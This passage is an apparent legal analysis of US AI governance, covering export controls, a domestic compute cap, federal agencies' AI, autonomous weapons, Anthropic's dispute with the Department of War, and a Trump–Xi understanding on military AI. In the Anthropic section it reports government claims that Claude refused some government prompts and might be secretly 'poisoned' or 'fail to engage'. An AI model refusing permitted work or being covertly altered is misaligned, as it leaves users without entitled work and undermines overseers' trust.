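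Commerce could answer that access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of the original's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct human-readable source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This comparison makes the letter's claim about foreign nationals inside the country hard to defend, though it does not cover users abroad.

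Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that "is informed" letters did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

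Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, saying suitable safeguards were in place. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that Commerce reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

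Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the letter was lawful. Developers must now plan for another such letter. Kessler told the committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework in Trump's June executive order.

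### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in places such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule to stop such rentals. The rule was to take effect when published in the Federal Register. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) gives 19 November as the expected publication date.

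The rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent with headquarters, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For 16-bit arithmetic, the limit therefore works out at

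12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

At that speed a run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years, even if the chips never slowed down. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer could not avoid it by spreading one run across several connected sites. It also applies to chips already abroad. Operators that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

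WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to be using the rule to claim new power over a service, whereas the Export Control Reform Act deals with items. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this authority. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now argues that an October 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered rentals. Its position is nevertheless stronger than in the Anthropic case, because the chips are physical goods that remain under US export law after they leave the country.

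### Could existing powers support the compute cap?

If the Commerce Department issued the compute cap as a regulation and OpenAI wanted to train a model with 10^27 operations in Texas, the government would have to show that an existing statute covers training runs inside the United States, that the condition that triggers the statute has been met, and that Congress allowed this kind of restriction.

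The Export Control Reform Act does not cover the run, because nothing leaves the country. The act regulates "in-country transfers", but it defines them as changes of use or user within a *foreign* country. The deemed-export rule comes closer to covering it, since access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce might therefore require licences for foreign employees who handle the weights of very large models. That would make some runs harder to staff, but a company could still use citizens and permanent residents. Commerce can control the export of the model if OpenAI later sends it abroad.

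Under IEEPA, a president could probably satisfy the emergency requirement by citing foreign spies who might steal the model, since courts rarely question emergency declarations. Finding foreign property to regulate would be harder. A foreign investor's small stake in OpenAI does not normally make the company's data centre foreign property. The Treasury's sanctions rules automatically block a company's assets only if sanctioned owners hold at least half of it.

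In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA did not authorise the tariffs Trump had placed on imports from most of the world. The act lets the president "regulate" importation, but the majority would not read that word as a power to tax. The ruling alone would not decide a case about the compute cap, because the cap is a prohibition and IEEPA allows prohibitions on some foreign transactions. But it suggests that the Court would resist reading a general verb in a sanctions law as authority to create a licensing system for American industry.

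A president might try to use IEEPA indirectly, by banning imports of advanced chips unless the buyer promised to stay below 10^26 operations. Many of these chips come from Taiwan, so the ban would apply to a real foreign transaction. But the condition would govern what an American company does at home after the sale, and it would not affect chips already in the country.

The Defense Production Act covers purely domestic business. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers. A president could find that AI chips are scarce and reserve some for defence work, which might delay a large commercial training run. But a shortage could not justify the compute cap, which would forbid an unlicensed run even if the chips would otherwise sit idle. Even a successful order would carry only small penalties and depend on Congress renewing the act.

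Courts would probably demand clearer authority than any of these statutes provides. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that an old provision on power-plant pollution did not let the Environmental Protection Agency shift the country's electricity supply away from coal. Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme, and opponents of a compute cap would point to the AI bills it has not passed.

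The major questions doctrine does not always have the support of a majority of the justices. In *Learning Resources*, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, while the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, but that argument would do little to protect a domestic rule, such as one on AI training in Texas.

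The government also could not rely on courts to defer to its own reading of these laws. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide the best reading themselves, although they may give weight to an interpretation that an agency has held consistently. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing would therefore count against a new claim that remote access is an export.

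*Loper Bright* relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that act. Government lawyers might argue that the exemption preserves some deference to Commerce's reading of the statute. But a judge deciding whether Commerce exceeded its powers must still interpret the statute that grants them.

### How agencies undo their rules

An agency that used notice and comment to adopt a rule must generally use it again to repeal the rule, and it must explain the change. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had decided that the automatic belts would do little good, but they had not explained why they did not require airbags instead.

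A new administration can still change policy to suit its own priorities. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court held that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. If Congress authorised the compute cap and Commerce adopted it through the ordinary process, a later administration that opposed it would probably need many months to repeal it, and developers would have to obey it in the meantime.

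Export rules can change much faster because they are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS could put the diffusion rule into effect on publication, and Lutnick imposed and withdrew the Anthropic requirement in 18 days. The exemption also removes the act's usual grounds for judicial review, so a challenger generally cannot rely on *State Farm* to demand reasons, but can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers.

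The exemption may not cover every step. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick argued that the Export Control Reform Act itself requires public notice before officials classify something as an emerging technology. If they are right, Commerce would have to consult the public before using that provision to control frontier models in general.

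## Whether limits on AI developers also bind the government's own AI

Most AI bills target companies, but the government also trains AI models and uses them in weapons and intelligence work. A statute that limits "developers" or "persons" may leave federal agencies free to do what it forbids companies to do.

### The presumption about "persons"

Many American prohibitions begin "no person may". "Person" includes companies, but courts presume that it excludes the federal government unless Congress shows otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail, a company, had accused the Postal Service of infringing its patent on a way of handling undeliverable mail. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent under a 2011 law that let "a person" other than the owner request a review. The Court held 6–3 that the Postal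 Service was not a "person" and could not use the procedure.

A statute's purpose can overcome the presumption. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents had tapped liquor smugglers' telephones, although a 1934 act provided that "no person" could intercept a message and divulge it without the sender's permission. The Court held that "no person" included federal agents. It said the presumption applied mainly where a law would otherwise take away an established government power or produce an absurd result, such as a speeding ticket for a police officer chasing a criminal.

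The compute cap avoids this problem because it names federal agencies. Without the words "federal agencies included", it would rely on the word "nobody", which might not cover the government. Someone who wanted to apply this shorter cap to the Department of Defense could cite *Nardone* and argue that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. But one department would then need another's permission to do its work. A court would probably want clearer evidence that Congress intended this, so the shorter cap would probably not bind agencies.

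A law that binds "persons" but exempts federal agencies would still affect much of the government's AI, because agencies buy most of their models from companies, which are "persons". The harder case is a laboratory that the government owns and a contractor runs, like most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. If a model were trained there on the department's orders, a court would have to decide whether the contractor shared the department's exemption.

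The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act raises the same difficulty. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so a system built by the Department of Defense could meet the definition as easily as one built by Google. But that definition doesn't determine which developers the ban covers. If the bill's definition of "person" lists only individuals and companies, the presumption would leave the department out. The penalties would support that reading, since no court can imprison or dissolve a department. The sponsors could remove the doubt by defining "person" to include every federal department and agency.

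### Federal-facility clauses

Congress has often put agencies under the same rules as everyone else. Military bases and weapons plants pollute heavily, so the main pollution statutes contain clauses that cover federal facilities. The Clean Water Act's clause requires federal departments to obey water-pollution rules "in the same manner, and to the same extent as any nongovernmental entity".

Even that wording did not make departments liable for every penalty. Ohio sued the Department of Energy over pollution from a uranium-processing plant at Fernald and asked for fines under two federal statutes and its own laws. The federal government is immune from such claims unless Congress clearly waives its immunity. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had allowed fines meant to force a department to obey a court order, but not fines that punish past violations.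 One reason was that the Clean Water Act imposed civil penalties on "persons", and its general definition of that word did not include the United States.

Congress responded within six months by amending the hazardous-waste law to define federal departments as "persons" and make them liable for fines. It did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act.

A drafter who wants the compute cap to be enforceable against agencies should therefore write two clauses, one requiring agencies to comply and one making them liable for penalties. Penalties would have a limited effect if the money went to the US Treasury, because the government would be paying itself. Ohio's claim was a bigger threat because the state would have kept some of the money.

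Federal-facility clauses also usually let the president exempt a facility if he finds an exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States". In the 1990s, former workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste. In 1995 Bill Clinton exempted the base from any hazardous-waste requirement that would have disclosed classified information, and later presidents renewed the exemption. A similar clause in an AI statute would let a president exempt a classified training run, which is probably the kind that supporters of the cap would most want it to cover.

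### State AI laws and federal agencies

A state cannot regulate a federal agency directly. This rule, called intergovernmental immunity, comes from the Supremacy Clause. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a postal driver who had carried the mail without a Maryland driving licence, because the state could not make federal employees prove their competence to it.

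Congress can waive the immunity, but it must do so clearly. An early version of the Clean Air Act required federal facilities to comply with state pollution requirements, and Kentucky took this to mean that army bases there needed state permits. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court disagreed because Congress had not plainly mentioned permits. Congress amended the act the next year to include them.

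California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act therefore cannot impose duties on the Department of Energy, even if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations at Livermore, California. The state can still regulate OpenAI when the company sells to the government, as long as the rule doesn't single out federal business. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington law that made it easier for sick workers to claim compensation if they had worked for federal contractors at the Hanford nuclear site. The law discriminated against the federal government because it raised costs only for federal contractors.

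### Congress and the commander in chief

If Congress expressly applied the compute cap to the armed forces, a president might object that the cap infringed his power as commander in chief. But the Constitution gives Congress the powers to raise the armies the president commands, fund them for up to two years at a time, declare war, and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces".

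As early as 1804, in *Little v. Barreme*, the Supreme Court enforced a limit set by Congress. During an undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships sailing from French ports as well. Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish* after it left a French port, and the Court made him pay damages even though he had followed orders.

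Presidents answer that Congress may not run a war. Chief Justice Salmon Chase accepted this in an 1866 opinion, writing that Congress can pass any law needed to fight a war except one that interferes with command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns. George W. Bush relied on a similar idea when he signed a ban on cruel treatment of prisoners in 2005, stating that he would interpret it consistently with his authority as commander in chief. This left open whether he would always obey the ban.

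Congress has a strong case for limiting the training of military AI, because such a limit concerns what equipment the forces may develop, and Congress already decides every year which ships, aircraft and missiles to pay for. A general rule that a human must approve each strike by an autonomous weapon would be more open to challenge, although Congress could defend it as a rule for governing the forces, like the ban on cruel treatment. A president would have the strongest case against a statute that told commanders which targets an AI system could attack in a war already under way.

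### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban these weapons. Many need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the forces receive them.

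The deputy secretary of defence can waive this senior review when there is an urgent military need. Officers must follow the directive while it is in force, but the secretary can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. A provision in the fiscal 2024 defence act requires him to report changes to the defence committees.

Congress has addressed AI in nuclear weapons, though weakly. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because this is a statement of policy, it does not forbid an officer to connect an AI model to the launch system. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which did not become law, would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful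 human control.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced bills on military AI in June 2026. Like the other pending bills, they will lapse in January unless Congress enacts them first. If Congress enacted a rule that the department "shall not" field a certain weapon, the deputy secretary could waive the rule only where the statute allowed. A future secretary would need a new law to remove it.

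### Contracts as limits on the government

A company can also limit the government's use of AI through its terms of sale. An agency that signs a contract with those terms is bound by them, and the company can sue for breach.

The firms in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) were savings institutions that had taken over failing rivals in the 1980s. Regulators had promised to let them count an accounting asset called goodwill toward their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left some of the firms with too little capital to stay in business. The firms got damages but did not regain the old treatment, because courts generally order the government to pay for breaking a contract rather than to perform it.

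The government can often avoid even paying damages for a broken contract. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it is not liable as a contractor for its public and general acts as a government. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant had bought silk from the army, which promised to ship it promptly. Another federal agency then banned silk from rail freight, and the price fell before the silk arrived. The merchant recovered nothing because the ban applied to everyone's silk. The doctrine failed in *Winstar* partly because the leading opinion found that Congress had acted largely to escape the government's own promises.

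Most federal contracts also contain a termination-for-convenience clause, which lets the government end the contract because its needs or preferences have changed. The company recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest. A court will rarely intervene unless the agency acted in bad faith. If a contract forbade the army to use a model in autonomous weapons, the army would have to respect that term while it kept the contract, but it could end the contract and buy a model from a company that imposed no such term.

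### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its AI through its usage policy. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War under an executive order of September 2025.) The policy let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the models.

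In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons, and existing law permits some bulk analysis of Americans' data, so the request covered uses that Anthropic's policy forbade. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on these two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

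On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing agencies such as the Department of Defense up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, which apparently would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

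Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, using two statutes that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March, because challenges under the newer statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

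| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

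### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The government had argued that bargaining over a contract is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. It said it could no longer trust the company, which might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. It attributed this distrust to an Anthropic executive's question about the model's use in a military operation and a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

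Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and an official had complained in the department's risk memo of the company's hostility in the press. The government's conduct also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days before he called the company a threat, and the day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

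The designation also failed under the statute. Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would be inadequate. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but it came from the official negotiating with Anthropic. As in *Accardi*, the government had broken its own rules. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

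Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. Lin held that the company had not shown that he clearly lacked this authority, but that agencies had acted unlawfully in following his order because it was retaliatory. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California protected Anthropic from punishment but did not require the government to accept the company's restrictions. The department could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and choose another supplier.

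### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and judicial management of the military's AI supply during a conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

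Anthropic argued that a designation under § 4713 requires malice, which Hegseth had not found, and that an immediate exclusion was not the only reasonable option. It also raised the free-speech and due-process claims that had succeeded in California. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, rejected all these arguments.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's reasoning. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and the department and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Katsas found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.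 Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 2018 act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

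The rulings may differ partly because the two statutes are worded differently, since an American company fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". But the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin treated the restrictions as written terms, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter Claude once the department had deployed it, and noted that the disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim about altering deployed models, but the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, so the same reasoning could apply to any supplier that insists on limits.

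Supporters of the department think it needs this power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker reason for a security designation, because the department could have ended its own contracts with Anthropic without one. Government lawyers argued in California that ordinary procurement powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin found no mention of this concern in the department's risk memo and pointed to existing rules on subcontractors.

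### The position in late 2026

The government's win in Washington matters more for defence work than the California ruling, because the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence contracts, whatever happened to the other designation. The California ruling still protects Anthropic against the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company.

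On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects it to rehear this case too. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude or accept any other supplier's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

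## When a promise between states is binding in international law

A foreign government normally has to rely on what the United States has promised it directly, whereas a supplier can sue the Pentagon under a contract and Congress can restrict the Pentagon by statute. On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If that agreement is legally binding, the United States would violate international law by letting an AI system start a major attack without human involvement. If it is a political commitment, China could accuse the United States of bad faith but not of breaking international law.

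### The intention to be bound

A promise between states is legally binding if they intended it to create duties under international law. Courts infer that intention from the wording of the promise and the circumstances in which the states made it.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the main rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document called a memorandum or a protocol can therefore be a treaty. Under the convention, spoken agreements can also be binding, although most of its rules concern written ones. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and treats most of its rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as a matter of legal duty.

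Government lawyers choose their verbs with this test in mind. "Shall", "undertake" and "enter into force" suggest a treaty, while "should", "intend" and "aim" suggest a political commitment. Drafters can also state explicitly whether a text is meant to be a treaty. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, accepted Europe's borders and promised to respect human rights, but they specified in the text that the Act was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

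### Who can commit a state

Under article 7 of the convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the country to a treaty without proof of authority. Other officials generally need a document authorising them ("full powers"). If someone without authority concludes a treaty, it has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Trump or Secretary of State Marco Rubio could therefore have made a binding promise in Shenzhen, whereas Bessent would normally have needed authorisation.

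Article 26 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, and under article 27, domestic law does not excuse a breach. If the United States promised China in a treaty to enforce the compute cap and Congress refused to pass the necessary statute, the United States would be in breach.

Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state can escape a treaty if its consent violated a domestic rule on who may make treaties, but only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation would have been obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria made a similar argument in a boundary dispute with Cameroon. The two countries' heads of state had signed a declaration on their maritime boundary in 1975, but Nigeria said its constitution at the time required approval by a military council. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, rejected the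 argument in 2002 because states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional law and can ordinarily assume that a head of state has authority to sign.

A later American president would find it equally hard to use article 46 to invalidate an AI agreement signed by a predecessor. Presidents often make binding agreements without a Senate vote, so a foreign government could seldom tell that a president had exceeded his powers by signing one.

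### A spoken reply, public statements and signed minutes

In 1919 Denmark wanted other countries to accept its rule over all of Greenland, and Norway wanted Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago. A Danish diplomat told Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim and hoped Norway would not oppose Denmark's. Ihlen replied orally on 22 July that his government would make no difficulties, and he made a written note of his reply.

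Norway nevertheless proclaimed sovereignty over part of eastern Greenland in 1931. In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the ICJ's predecessor ruled for Denmark. It held that a foreign minister binds his country when he gives such a reply to another state's diplomat on a matter within his responsibilities. Norway was therefore obliged not to contest Danish rule over Greenland or occupy any part of it.

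A state can even bind itself without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers announced in several public statements that France would hold no more atmospheric tests after that summer's series. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the Court held that these statements bound France, although no other state had accepted them or given anything in return. It dismissed the cases because Australia and New Zealand already had what they wanted.

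The decision has always had critics, partly because France had refused to take part in the case and never told the Court that it meant to accept a legal duty. The Court warned that judges should read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. When France prepared to resume underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because the earlier case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

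In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. The two states disputed some islands and areas of seabed, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed minutes that gave the Saudi king until the following May to find a solution, after which the parties could take the dispute to the ICJ. Qatar filed a case in July 1991. Bahrain's minister said he had meant to sign only a political statement. The Court held that his intentions didn't matter, because he had signed a text that recorded commitments his government had accepted, not just a summary of a discussion.

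These cases do not make every remark by a leader legally binding. Mali's president told a journalist in 1975 that his country would accept an African commission's decision on its disputed frontier, even if the commission drew the line through Mali's capital. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the ICJ held that the remark did not bind Mali. The two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one, whereas France could hardly have signed a treaty with every country that cared about its tests.

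### The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a CNBC interview, using "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the interview: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

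These versions would restrict armies differently. If a general released a swarm of drones that chose their own targets, the attack would meet the second version's requirement that a human launch the operation. It would violate the first version, because the drones would be making military decisions without a human. Neither version defines "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would arguably still be involved.

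The understanding is arguably binding. Both presidents had full authority to commit their countries, and the Ihlen case did not depend on a signed document. Like Denmark and Norway, the two countries apparently exchanged promises on a matter of state policy. Bessent also said that "both sides agree" on the result and presented it as a major achievement of the trip.

But Ihlen answered a specific request, and his words are known. Nobody has published what Trump and Xi said, and according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. Xi did call on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but that is a general aim with no rule for armed forces. In his television interview, Bessent was reporting a promise. A Treasury secretary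 could not make one for the United States on military matters that way, let alone for China.

The leaders put other promises in writing that day, in a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war or should ever fight one, and promises talks on nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. As in the case about Mali, the two sides could easily have written a text, so the absence of one counts against a legal promise.

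Trump's own remarks also describe rules that the two countries have yet to write. At the White House on 20 November, he said that he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit in Shenzhen, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

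On this evidence, the understanding is a political commitment. An official record of the meeting could change that conclusion if it showed that the two presidents made each other precise promises, but a court would need much more than Bessent's summary to find the understanding legally binding.

### The 2024 nuclear statement and the incident channel

Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that was better documented. After they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments published accounts in which the leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

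| | November 2024 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Human control over nuclear use | AI dialogue and incident channel | Human involvement in military decisions |
| Written record | Each government's account | Each government's list of results | None published |
| Main verb | "affirmed the need" | "agree to establish" (Chinese text) | "should" (Bessent) |
| Probable status | Political commitment | Political commitment | Political commitment |

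In the 2024 statement, "affirmed the need" describes a view that the two leaders shared. It doesn't oblige either country to do anything, such as keeping software out of its launch systems or letting the other side check. Someone could argue that the statement is binding because two heads of state made it, both governments published it, and its subject is clear. Even without binding force, it is more useful to each government than the Shenzhen understanding, because neither can easily deny having made it.

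The September announcement is a closer case. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and that the next exchange in the dialogue "will occur in November 2026". The White House fact sheet, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also announces the dialogue and the channel. A treaty can consist of two related documents, and lawyers avoid the word "agree" when they don't want to create legal duties. China could cite *Qatar v. Bahrain* and argue that the matching texts record commitments, not just a conversation.

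However, the foreign ministers in that case signed a single text, while Washington and Beijing each published its own. The dialogue is about "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one. The Chinese list also includes a recollection of the Second World War alliance and a welcome for two giant pandas going to Zoo Atlanta. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". All this makes a binding agreement about a communications link harder to infer from a fact sheet, but does not rule one out.

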